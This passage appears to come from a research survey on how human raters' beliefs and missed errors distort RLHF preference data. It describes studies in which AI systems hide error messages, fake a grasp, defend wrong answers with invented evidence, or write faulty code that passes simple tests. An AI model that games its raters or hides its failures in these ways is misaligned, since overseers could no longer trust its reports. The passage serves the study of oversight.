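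Their example is an AI assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose that a failed installation with a visible error is worth −5 to the rater, an untouched computer is worth 0, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −6 because it is harder to fix. The rater sees a log without errors and thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid one. The rater therefore values the log at 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6, which is better than −5. The rater picks the hidden failure over the visible one, even though it is worse by their own values. Ordinary RLHF would record this as a preference for hiding errors.

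Lang and colleagues prove that if what happened fully determines the record, training on such ratings favors work that looks good to the rater. When the resulting behavior falls short of the best available, it shows "deceptive inflation", "overjustification", or both. In deceptive inflation, the system makes its work look better than it is, for example by hiding the error. In overjustification, it gives up some real performance to make a good impression, for example by filling the log with needless detail to show that everything went well.

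A developer who knows the rater's beliefs can partly correct for this by reading the rating above as a judgment of a computer that the rater thinks is probably untouched. Lang and colleagues show that with enough ratings, this sometimes determines the rater's values completely, apart from an arbitrary zero point. In other cases the values remain ambiguous. For example, if an untouched computer and a hidden failure always produce the same log, the ratings reveal only the weighted average of −0.6. Values of 0 for an untouched computer and −6 for a hidden failure give this average, but so do −1 and +3, since 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 3 = −0.6. A system trained on the second pair would try to hide failures.

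The ambiguity can be large enough to allow arbitrarily bad results. Still, small experiments by Lang and colleagues suggest that modeling what raters can't see improves performance. They consider their assumption about how people make choices to be optimistic, because real raters don't weigh probabilities so neatly.

### Beliefs about what will happen next

Raters can see everything on the screen and still disagree about what will happen next. A chess player who cares only about winning may prefer a clip in which the opponent loses a queen. If training treats her choice as a judgment of the clip alone, the system may learn to value capturing queens for its own sake.

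Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, add the rater's expectations to the score. A clip's score is the reward earned during the clip plus the future reward that the rater expects from the position in which it ends:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_{\text{end}})$$

The reward $r$ represents the rater's goal, and the forecast $V$ reflects their beliefs about how to reach it, which may be false. Suppose a rater wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and wrongly thinks that if it leaves the grid on the left, it will reappear on the right. She will favor clips that end at the left edge. An earlier method, which scores each move against the best possible move, would treat her beliefs about the grid as correct and attribute her preference to a reward at the edge itself. In Marklund and Van Roy's model, the edge can have a high forecast but no reward.

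The reward and the forecast can be separated because the same position can appear in the middle of one clip and at the end of another. When two clips end in the same position, the forecasts cancel and only the rewards can explain the choice. Marklund and Van Roy prove an "alignment theorem" under two conditions. Some reward function must describe how the rater ranks complete futures, and the rater must compare clips by imagining how each would continue, using one consistent but not necessarily accurate picture of the world. Then, if a reward and a forecast together fit all the rater's choices, the reward ranks complete futures as the rater does. Marklund and Van Roy see a clear connection to Savage and suggest deriving their conditions from more basic ones, as he did.

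The method was tested on two simulated raters who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 25-square grid. One rater knew that the walls were solid, and the other thought the robot could pass through them and come out on the opposite side. The raters made different choices, but the method recovered the same goal from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons of very short clips to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a large number of comparisons for such a small grid. Learning was slower when the forecasts were large compared with the rewards, and faster when all the clips ended in the same place.

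The method fails if a rater instead scores each move against what they wrongly believe is the best one. It also assumes that the rater can see from the clip whether their goal is being met, and Marklund and Van Roy say that their results rely heavily on clips that show outcomes. Most chatbot answers don't show outcomes. Ines cares about what happens to the tenant, which hasn't happened yet when she rates the answer. Her good wish and her false belief about the lease would therefore both affect the forecast, and the method does not separate them there.

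### Beliefs about what the system can do

A rater may also have a view of the system's abilities. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The short road is better for a perfect driver but dangerous for a clumsy one. A rater who overestimates the car's skill may choose the short road and so teach a clumsy car to take a route where it could go over the edge, even though she and the developer have the same goals.

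This model scores each action by how much better it would be than the system's usual behavior, if the system had the abilities the rater imagines. In simulations on a grid with cliffs, training generally went best when the rater had an accurate belief about how often the system moved at random. When it moved at random half the time, an accurate belief gave an average result of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for a belief that the system had perfect control. But when it moved at random 10% of the time, the belief in perfect control gave a better result (3.11) than the accurate belief (1.47).

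To test whether people rate this way, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 participants and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group watched a video of a self-driving car that obeyed the law and safely overtook a slower car. Another watched the car drift across lanes and crash. The third saw no video. All participants then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, each pairing a faster clip with a more cautious one.

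After attention checks and other quality filters, 146 participants remained. The researchers randomly dropped a few to get equal groups of 46, and used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence. People who had seen the crash video preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen the safe one ($p$ = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If one person were picked at random from each group, the crash-video viewer would be the more cautious one 31 percentage points more often than the safe-video viewer would. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

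The random assignment is good evidence that the videos changed some ratings. It is weaker evidence that they did so by changing beliefs about the car, because a crash could also make people care more about safety. Dandekar and colleagues tried to check this by asking participants which skills the car should learn. GPT-4 scored the replies, and the scores were lower after the crash video, so beliefs about the car probably changed, but values may have changed too. The confidence filter is another concern, because the videos may have affected how confident people felt and therefore whose answers were analyzed.

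### Crediting what the rater thought they saw

In the robot-hand case, evaluators praised a hand that only seemed to grasp the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang's later paper with Patrick Forré, starts from the idea that the praise should be credited to the behavior the evaluators believed they saw. If a developer knows the evaluators believed the hand was holding the ball, their high rating is evidence that they value grasping. The system can then learn to grasp, even though no video showed it grasping the ball.

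Lang and Forré doubt that people form probabilities over everything that might have happened. In their model, a rater thinks about a few features of the work, such as whether a piece of code runs and whether it is secure. Each feature has a true strength, a strength the rater believes it has, and a value to the rater. The rating is the sum of believed strength times value over all features. The actual worth of the work, by the rater's own standards, is the same sum with true strengths in place of believed ones.

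If the developer knows how strong the rater believes each feature to be, each rating gives an equation about the rater's values. In one example, a child scores stories that differ in rule-breaking, non-linear plot, scariness and moral lessons. Her scores for four suitable stories are enough to show that she likes non-linear plots (+2) and a little fear (+1), and dislikes moral lessons (−1) and rule-breaking (−2). An assumption about her values can replace one of the ratings. If the developer knows that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree, three stories are enough.

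Raters need not notice every flaw for a developer to separate their values from their errors, but they must notice some examples of each kind. Suppose a programmer gives +3 to working code with a security flaw that she misses. If she never notices a security flaw in anything she rates, her ratings don't depend on how much she values security, and a developer could conclude that she hates such flaws or loves them. Now suppose she also rates a similar piece of code in which she does see the flaw, and gives it −4. The difference shows that she takes off seven points for the flaw, so the developer can correct the first rating to −4, even though the programmer still hasn't noticed the flaw in that code.

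All this assumes that the developer knows the features and what the rater believed about them. Lang and Forré show that a richer model can replace the true one, as long as it can express the same values and beliefs and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building this richer model from a large AI. The AI's internal representation of the work would supply the true features. The rater's beliefs about those features would come from the same AI told to think like a typical human evaluator, or from an earlier, less capable version of it. They haven't tested the proposal and call it preliminary. They also warn that an AI told to think like a rater may change what it writes while its internal representation still contains the truth.

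### Two pairs of answers

A small example shows how the arithmetic could work for chatbot answers. Suppose that only correctness and style matter to raters:

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = w \times (\text{difference in believed correctness}) + v \times (\text{difference in style})$$

Both differences are A's amount minus B's. A difference in believed correctness of −0.5 could mean that the rater gives A a 25% chance of being right and B a 75% chance. A difference in style of −1 means that B is one unit more polished. The weights $w$ and $v$ are the rater's values, which the developer wants to find.

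Two raters each judge two pairs of answers many times. They hold the same beliefs and each pick answer A 27% of the time on pair 1, a log-odds of −1.

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in believed correctness | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Difference in style | −1 | 0 |
| Log-odds of choosing A, first rater | −1 | −1 |
| Log-odds of choosing A, second rater | −1 | 0 |

From pair 1 alone, the developer can't tell whether these raters prefer B because they think it is correct or because it is polished. In pair 2 the styles are equal, so only correctness can matter. The first rater still prefers B, which gives $-0.5w = -1$ and so $w = 2$. Correctness then explains her whole preference on pair 1, so $v = 0$. The second rater is indifferent on pair 2, so $w = 0$, and pair 1 gives $v = 1$.

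In fact A is right and B is wrong on pair 1, so the true difference in correctness is +1. Substituting this for the believed difference gives an estimate of each rater's informed preference. The first rater's log-odds become 2 × 1 = 2, and she now chooses A 88% of the time. The second rater's stay at −1, and he still chooses A 27% of the time. The first rater's ratings of this pair therefore need correcting and the second's do not, even though the two sets of ratings are identical. The calculation also assumes that learning the facts would change the raters' beliefs but not $w$ or $v$.

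The estimate depends heavily on the developer being right about the rater's beliefs. Suppose that on pair 2 the first rater thought A was more likely to be correct, with a difference of +0.5. She would then prefer A, with log-odds of +1. A developer who thinks her belief was −0.5 will calculate $w = -2$ and conclude that she prefers wrong answers. To fit pair 1 as well, the developer has to set $v = 2$. Putting in the true correctness difference now gives log-odds of −4, so the "corrected" rater chooses A 2% of the time, when the right figure is 88%. Leaving her rating uncorrected would have been better. The developer can't detect the mistake from the fit, because the formula fits both of her ratings perfectly.

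Asking raters what they believe, instead of guessing, can still mislead a developer, because people may choose first and find the reason afterwards. There is also some evidence that disliking an answer makes raters see more errors in it. Suppose the second rater, who cares only about style, always reports a belief that suits his choice. On pair 1 he says that B is probably correct, with a difference of −0.5. On pair 2 he has no preference and reports a difference of 0. If his reported difference is always half his log-odds, then $w = 2$ and $v = 0$ fit all his ratings. So do his real weights, $w = 0$ and $v = 1$, and many combinations in between. More pairs won't show which weights are right, because his reported beliefs vary exactly with style. A developer who trusts his reports will predict an 88% chance that he would choose A on pair 1 if he knew the facts, when the chance would actually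 stay at 27%.

Savage's bets could help here, because a rater who has to stake money on B being correct risks losing it by calling B correct only to justify preferring it. The bets would not expose a rater who liked B's style and then sincerely came to believe its claims.

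## Ratings checked against known answers

Researchers can count raters' mistakes without modeling what the raters believed if they already know the right answers. Since 2023, several groups have done this by checking ratings against careful readers' judgments, test programs or web searches. Their counts show how often raters accept false statements, but usually not why. A rater who picks a wrong answer may have missed the error, like Ines, or noticed it and not minded, like Maya.

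### What goes into an overall score

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied what raters respond to when they give a single quality score. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by four language models and the rest by people. One group of crowdworkers scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error: harmful content, bad grammar, claims to be or act like a person, repetition, refusal of a reasonable request, wrong formatting, irrelevance, factual errors, misrepresentation of the request, and self-contradiction.

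The researchers then fitted a regression that predicts the overall score from the errors. The weight on each kind of error is the expected drop in score when that error is present. Refusals had the largest weight, while factual errors and misrepresentations had much smaller ones. Four kinds of error had no weight, but these occurred in fewer than 1% of the texts, so the result is weak evidence about whether raters mind, for example, harmful content.

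The regression may underestimate how much raters care about whether an answer is true, compared with how much they care about getting one. Crowdworkers also marked the errors, and they agreed with each other less about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94). When people often mark an error wrongly, a regression tends to underestimate how much it matters. The raters who gave the scores may also have overlooked errors that the other group found.

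In one attention check, Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers a text that a model had written for a different request, such as a summary of another article. The crowdworkers correctly rated these texts as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, although neither depends on the request and the instructions said to judge facts regardless of it. The researchers suspect that people quickly form an overall impression and then assume that a bad answer contains errors. Some crowdworkers may instead have confused "false" with "false about this article". In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) found similar confusion among people who evaluated several chatbots over three rounds. These evaluators often failed to distinguish between correctness, relevance and consistency, and relied more on fluency as the tasks became denser.

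### Confident writing

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously. The tone might change how many errors the texts really contained, so the researchers carefully checked a sample of about 300 texts themselves.

| Hidden instruction | Texts in which crowdworkers marked a factual error | Texts in which the researchers did |
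|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write authoritatively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative texts contained the most errors, but crowdworkers marked the fewest in them. By our calculation, crowdworkers marked about 57% as many errors as the researchers did in the cautious texts, 21% in the ordinary ones and 9% in the authoritative ones. The cautious texts probably had fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

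These crowdworkers were looking for errors and had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. People who only choose the answer they prefer have less reason to check. The researchers knew what they were testing and acknowledge that their own judgments were not strictly unbiased, but the bias would have to be large to explain a gap of 22 percentage points.

Texts that seemed more assertive also got higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. The correlation doesn't show whether assertiveness raised the scores or good answers sound more assertive.

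### Agreement with the user

Raters may also favor answers that agree with the person asking. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset of human preferences. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs, and the researchers used these features to predict the raters' choices. They predicted 71.3% of choices correctly on new pairs, about the same as a large reward model trained on the same data.

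Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose, though not always the best. Its effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. People were also more likely to choose truthful answers. When Sharma and colleagues offered people a choice between a correction and a well-written answer that confirmed a user's mistake, people tended to prefer the correction, but not reliably.

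Agreeing with a user is only a fault when the user is wrong. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had an AI grader judge how valid each user's claim was and how much each answer agreed with it. They applied the grader to three datasets, including the one Sharma and colleagues had used. In the table, the gap is the percentage of comparisons in which raters preferred the answer that agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which they preferred the one that agreed less.

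| Dataset | Gap, all comparisons | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and in all three datasets the most common result was that both answers were equally agreeable. Much of the preference appears where the user was right, which suggests that part of what looked like a preference for flattery was a reasonable preference for correct answers. A reward model trained on these ratings could still learn to favor agreement in general, including with users who are wrong.

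Chatbot Arena is the exception, with a large gap on invalid moral claims. Its voters are members of the public who judge answers to their own questions, whereas Anthropic's crowdworkers only imagined they had written the requests. People probably enjoy being told they behaved well more when the behavior was really their own. This explanation is only a guess, because the datasets differ in other ways too, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues also think the raters' role affects the results.

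### Length and citations

AI systems that search the web usually cite sources in their answers, and readers may check those sources or merely find them reassuring. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from members of the public who compared two such answers to their own questions. Voters favored longer answers and answers with more citations. For about 800 conversations, an AI system also checked whether each cited page supported the claim it was cited for.

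Voters seem to have given irrelevant citations nearly as much credit as supporting ones. In a Bradley-Terry model, supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones had 0.27. If two answers are otherwise equal, a one-unit increase in either type on the study's normalized scale raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

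Miroyan and colleagues stress that the study is correlational, and answers with many citations may be better in other ways. The study also does not show whether voters opened the links. Voters could not have known that a page was irrelevant without opening it, and some who did open it might have been glad of a page on a related topic.

Researchers who judge answers in their own line of work seem less easily impressed by length and large numbers of citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions, judged by 102 researchers. An answer that drew on a wider spread of sources was more likely to win, by 1.8 percentage points for a difference of one standard deviation. But having more citations in total made an answer 3.5 points less likely to win, and length made no significant difference.

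A smaller set of 169 comparisons, judged by people who had doctorates or were studying for them, showed the same pattern. These judges also penalized answers whose numbered citations did not match the reference list. Hou and colleagues did not measure whether the cited sources supported the claims, which is much harder to check. Their results are therefore compatible with the finding about irrelevant citations, but suggest that people's preference for long answers or many references is not fixed. Even among the public voters, the effect of length was less than half as large on simple factual questions.

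### Errors that become harder to notice

If raters miss certain errors, RLHF may teach a model to make more of them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people judge a model's outputs from before and after RLHF. In the reading task, 35 evaluators saw a passage of several thousand words, a question with two possible answers, and the model's answer with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test cases.

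| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | Evaluators' judgments that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward learned from ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% before, 65.1% after | 42.9% before, 58.5% after |
| Reading, reward learned from Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% before, 70.2% after | 40.8% before, 48.2% after |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 18.3 points more after | 31.3% before, 45.7% after |

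Training barely made the models more accurate, but people approved of their work more often. In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. The models had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the few simple tests people usually tried.

Evaluators earned $3 for a correct judgment in the reading task and $1.50 for a wrong one. Like Savage's bets, this gave them a reason to look for the truth whatever kind of argument they liked, so most of their wrong judgments probably came from errors they had missed. But they had only three minutes, which is too short for most people to read the passage. Wen and colleagues chose tight limits because real raters also work under time pressure, and people with an hour might do much better. The models were also small, even for 2024.

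In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model's explanation helps a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. Plain accuracy is a poor measure of this, because if a model is right 90% of the time, a reader who accepts everything will be right 90% of the time too. The researchers sorted answers into four groups, by whether the answer was right and whether a rater could judge it correctly without the explanation. They averaged raters' accuracy with the explanation across the groups, giving each equal weight, so that someone who accepts everything scores 50%.

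Across five sets of mathematical and factual questions, the most accurate of seven models tended to produce the least helpful explanations, and the difference came mainly from their wrong answers. Training on preferences seemed to make this worse. Raters missed some of one small model's wrong answers to school mathematics problems when they saw only the answer. When they also saw the explanation, they caught 71.7% of these errors before the model was trained on preferences and 60.2% after.

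These comparisons used AI models in place of human raters. To check whether the models were a fair substitute, Zhu and colleagues asked 19 undergraduates to judge competition mathematics answers, half of them with explanations. The models agreed with the students moderately well. The students were right 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% with them, a difference of about four judgments in 152. The explanations didn't help the students much, but the study is too small to show that they did harm.

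Better models also make less noticeable mistakes simply because they get the easy questions right, which leaves only errors on hard questions, where anyone would struggle to spot them. Sorting the answers by difficulty removes some of this effect but probably not all. The cause may not matter much to developers who rely on human raters, since the errors are hard to catch either way. The stronger models in the study, such as Grok-4 and DeepSeek-V3, are no longer the best available, and the study did not use human raters to compare stronger and weaker models. Newer models' errors are plausibly harder for people to notice, but there is little direct evidence.

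### Missed or tolerated

Suppose a false statement lowers an answer's average score by 0.2 points. This average depends on how many raters notice the statement and how much they mind it:

$$\text{average penalty} = \text{share who notice} \times \text{penalty among those who notice}$$

If a false statement lowers a response's average score by 0.2 points, one rater in five may have noticed it and taken off a full point, or every rater may have noticed it and taken off 0.2 points. The average doesn't distinguish these cases, much as a rater's choices reveal only the product of $\beta$ and the gap in values. In the first case, the developer should help raters find errors. In the second, the raters have already noticed the falsehood and don't think it matters much.

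We can tell these cases apart by giving raters the fact and asking them again. If everyone learns that the statement is false, the average penalty should rise to one point in the first case and stay at 0.2 in the second. The increase might be smaller if the raters who had already noticed the error were the ones who cared most about accuracy. After reading the lease clause, Ines would switch to answer A and Maya would stay with B.

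Such an experiment would need a second group of raters who are asked again without learning anything new, because some people change their answers anyway. It would also have to present the fact neutrally, by showing raters the clause itself and letting them draw their own conclusion. If raters read a note saying "B is wrong" instead, they would learn which answer the developer hopes to hear.

No published study seems to have asked the same raters to compare the same pair of AI answers before and after giving them a fact, so it is unknown how many ratings would change. The existing evidence suggests that raters miss many errors. In Hosking and colleagues' study, raters missed most errors even when told to look for them. In Wen and colleagues' study, they missed more errors after the model was trained with RLHF, even though they were paid to be right. But neither study pointed out the errors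 and asked the same raters to choose again, so the results don't show that raters would care about those errors if they saw them.

Hosking and colleagues also found that crowdworkers who had checked a text for errors gave overall scores that followed the errors more closely than the scores of people who hadn't checked. Looking for errors may have led the workers to give them more weight. But the same people marked the errors and gave the scores, so those who disliked a text may have marked more errors in it, as they seem to have done with the misplaced texts.

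### Evidence, verdicts and debate

The experiments that come closest to supplying the fact were done at Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked raters who had not been selected for skill at fact-checking to check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Working alone with a web browser, the raters were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of several raters was right 80.6% of the time. An AI fact-checker that could search the web was right 87.7% of the time.

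On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker reported the lowest confidence, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. The researchers used these sentences to test whether AI help improved people's judgment. Different groups of raters saw different parts of the fact-checker's work, such as its search results, quotations from web pages, its reasoning, its verdict or its confidence. One group saw a kind of debate, in which the AI argued both that the sentence was accurate and that it wasn't.

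Showing raters search results and quotations, without the AI fact-checker's reasoning or verdict, was the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. These raters were right 73.3% of the time. When the fact-checker's verdict was right, they were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. When its verdict was wrong, they did no worse than raters without help (64.0% against 61.5%).

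Raters who saw the quotations, the reasoning and the verdict together did better still when the AI was right, reaching 86%. But when the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than people working alone, and the gains and losses roughly canceled out. Showing raters the AI's confidence didn't prevent this, even though the figures were fairly accurate and raters saw several warnings that the AI might be mistaken. The debate neither helped nor misled raters, perhaps because they ignored it.

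Assistance also became less useful as raters gained experience. In a later round, raters from the same pool were right 82.7% of the time on the full set without assistance. Quotations no longer improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences, and the full package of reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced it. An assistant that helps new raters could therefore make their ratings worse than having no assistant if a developer keeps using it as they gain experience.

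For a developer who only wants accurate labels, dividing the work between people and AI worked better than using either alone. When Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict where it was confident and otherwise used the majority vote of raters with quotations, accuracy on the full set reached 91.3%. They report that an earlier system, CriticGPT, which points out flaws in other models' outputs, also did better than individual people, but that people working with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone.

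We can't tell from these results how many raters changed their minds, because each group judged the sentences only once, with or without help. A gain of eight percentage points could mean that the quotations corrected eight raters in a hundred and misled none, or that they corrected fifteen and misled seven. The raters also judged whether a sentence was true, not which answer they preferred, so Maya could have scored perfectly on this test and still chosen answer B.

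People's attitudes toward AI can affect how well they use its help. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) describes an experiment in which people corrected tables of emissions data that an AI had filled in. They had a weak tendency to leave errors in place, which also saved them work. People who liked AI less were more accurate, because they let fewer errors through. This finding covers fewer than half of the participants, because the rest did not answer the survey about attitudes.

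### Questions without an answer key

All these methods need checkable answers, but some of those answers are more certain than others. Wen and colleagues could run each program on dozens of tests. For their reading questions, they relied on agreement among three to five people who had unlimited time, and Jain and colleagues relied on especially careful raters. The last two standards are good, but they are human judgments and could share a mistake with the ratings they are meant to check.

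Many requests have no single right answer. Simple factual questions made up only 19.3% of the requests in Miroyan and colleagues' collection. Most of the others asked for things like advice, analysis or creative writing. Researchers can check every fact in the answers to those requests, but for a travel plan, that would not show whether a rater was right to prefer a quiet beach to a busy city.

Moral questions are even harder. The grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used has a separate label for claims that rest on faith or values, so it doesn't have to call them true or false. But it still labeled some moral and interpersonal claims invalid, and the largest gap in their results, the 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, depends on those labels. Suppose a user says she was right to skip a friend's wedding, and the grader labels this invalid. If she prefers the answer that supports her, she may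 have been swayed by flattery, or she may disagree with the grader about what friends owe each other.

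## Raters asked for reasons and a second look

When there is no answer key, researchers can ask raters to explain their choices and later ask whether they stand by them. Karl would probably notice on a second reading that he had misread answer A, while Maya would give the same rating again for the same reason. The standard is the rater's own considered view, so nobody else has to declare a rating wrong.

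### Four annotators judge their own labels

In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried this on natural language inference. Annotators assume that one sentence, the premise, is true and decide whether another, the hypothesis, is then true (entailment), is false (contradiction) or could be either (neutral).

Four annotators (Master's students in computational linguistics and one of the researchers) labeled 500 items. They could give an item several labels but had to explain each label in one sentence, and they wrote 1,933 explanations in total. At least a month later, the same four read all the explanations for each item, with names removed, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. These included their own explanations, which they may have recognized. They worked separately and did not have to agree.

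Weber-Genzel and colleagues call a label an error if none of the annotators who gave it still stands by their own explanation. If two people chose "neutral" and one of them still stands by her explanation, the label doesn't count as an error. An annotator who answers "I don't know" about their own explanation is counted as not standing by it.

In one item, the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints (advertising inserts) might be as low as 5 or 6 cents each, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5.

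| Label | Explanation, in short | Its author, later | The other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | $5 for a piece of newspaper | withdrew it | all rejected it |
| Neutral | the premise says only how low the price may be | upheld it | all accepted it |
| Neutral | the premise gives no maximum price | upheld it | all accepted it |
| Contradiction | the premise says 5 or 6 cents, not $5 | withdrew it | two accepted it, one rejected it |

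Only the "neutral" label remains. The annotator who chose "contradiction" seems to have realized that a lowest price doesn't rule out a higher one. Two colleagues still found the explanation acceptable, so a vote among the other annotators would have kept the label even though its author had rejected it.

One annotator made a simpler error on an item about Jesuits in Asia, justifying "entailment" by writing that the speaker does not understand. Neither sentence in the item is about understanding, so the explanation may have been meant for another item. All four annotators, including the one who wrote it, rejected the explanation.

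Overall, annotators upheld 88.6% of their own explanations. Weber-Genzel and colleagues report that annotators identified their own errors in 37.6% of the items, but this seems to count every item where someone withdrew an explanation. If we count each label once per item, only 129 of 878 labels meet the stricter definition of an error, so at most 129 items, or about 26%, can contain one.

Removing the withdrawn labels raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Errors had therefore caused some of the disagreement, but much of it remained after the annotators reconsidered. Removing labels that most of the other annotators rejected raised alpha further, to 0.69, but this increase is less informative because discarding labels that others reject is almost bound to make the remaining labels agree more.

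A label's popularity was only a rough guide to whether its author would withdraw it. In an earlier project, 100 crowdworkers had labeled each of these items. Of the 100 labels the crowd had chosen least often, 35 were errors, compared with about 15 in a random 100. Approval from the other three annotators was a better guide, since 47 of the 100 labels with the fewest approvals were errors. But for most of the 100 lowest-ranked labels on either measure, the annotator who gave the label still stood by it.

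### Explanations written by AI models

The two rounds took each annotator about 41 hours. Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025), in *EVADE*, tested whether language models could do the same work. They asked four models from the Llama and Qwen families to write explanations for each possible label on the same 500 items, and let them skip any label they could not reasonably justify. The models almost never skipped one. Three of the four explained all three labels on every item, whereas the human annotators had together explained an average of 1.76 labels per item.

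Each model then scored its own explanations from 0 to 1. The scores depended heavily on what else the model could see. The larger Llama model's scores averaged 0.85 when it rated its explanations one at a time, but 0.65 when it saw all its explanations for an item together.

Low scores matched the human withdrawals only weakly. In the best setup, the human annotators had withdrawn 31 of the 100 lowest-scoring labels. GPT-4 had done better in the original study, with 46, but it was scoring explanations that people had written. Newer models may do better than any of these.

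Zuo and colleagues also tested whether removing errors improves training. They trained two small language models to predict how the 100 crowdworkers had split on other items. When they removed, before training, the labels that the human annotators had withdrawn, the gap between the predicted and actual splits grew from 0.170 to 0.251 for one model and from 0.167 to 0.247 for the other, where 0 is a perfect match.

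This result doesn't show that the withdrawn labels were right. The crowdworkers never had a chance to withdraw their own mistakes, so the split the models had to predict probably contains many mistaken labels. A model trained on cleaner labels could fit that split less well for this reason alone.

### Why raters split over chatbot answers

A preference between two chatbot answers can rest on taste alone, unlike a label in language inference, which is supposed to follow from the premise. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied such preferences in two public datasets. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each answer for helpfulness, and the researchers inferred preferences from the differences in scores.

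A pair counted as diverging if raters preferred different answers, unless all the preferences were slight or ties. By this measure, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. Pairs with strong preferences on both sides made up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2.

The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. The most relevant ones are:

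| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty of the answer | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

In a typical disagreement about length, the question was whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer had 356 words and the other had 53. A disagreement can have several causes, so the percentages for the ten categories add up to about 160% in each dataset. An error may therefore have contributed to a disagreement that was also about length or format.

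Three of the researchers did the coding. They developed the categories on 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and checked their agreement on 50 more. Agreement was about 0.6 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and here required coders to choose exactly the same set of causes. A measure that gives credit for partial matches was slightly higher, at 0.68 and 0.62. Because the samples were small and agreement was moderate, differences of a few percentage points mean little.

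Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not annotators' errors. Xu and colleagues cite a figure of under a quarter for pure error, which comes from the same coding. But the error category covers mistakes in the AI's answers, such as invented facts. Raters who chose a flawed answer may have missed the flaw or tolerated it, and only those who missed it made an error.

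The other categories could also hide raters' errors. Researchers can see that one necklace answer is seven times as long as the other, but not whether a rater skimmed it or clicked at random. None of the ten categories covers careless rating. If two raters had disagreed about the lease, the coders could correctly have listed both length and a factual error as causes without knowing whether the rater who chose B was like Ines or like Maya.

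The main conclusion may well be right, because many of the examples look like matters of taste. But it depends on how the researchers interpreted the pairs, and the raters might have described their own reasons differently.

### Raters who discuss their disagreements

Raters can also explain themselves to each other. *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) analyzed discussions in 308 groups of two or three crowdworkers who had labeled the same text differently. Some groups discussed whether an Amazon review was sarcastic, and others whether a sentence said that a person had lived or died in a certain place, a question that official guidelines can settle.

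After two rounds of written discussion, each worker privately chose a label again or marked the case "irresolvable". Schaekermann and colleagues considered a disagreement resolved if everyone in the group chose the same label.

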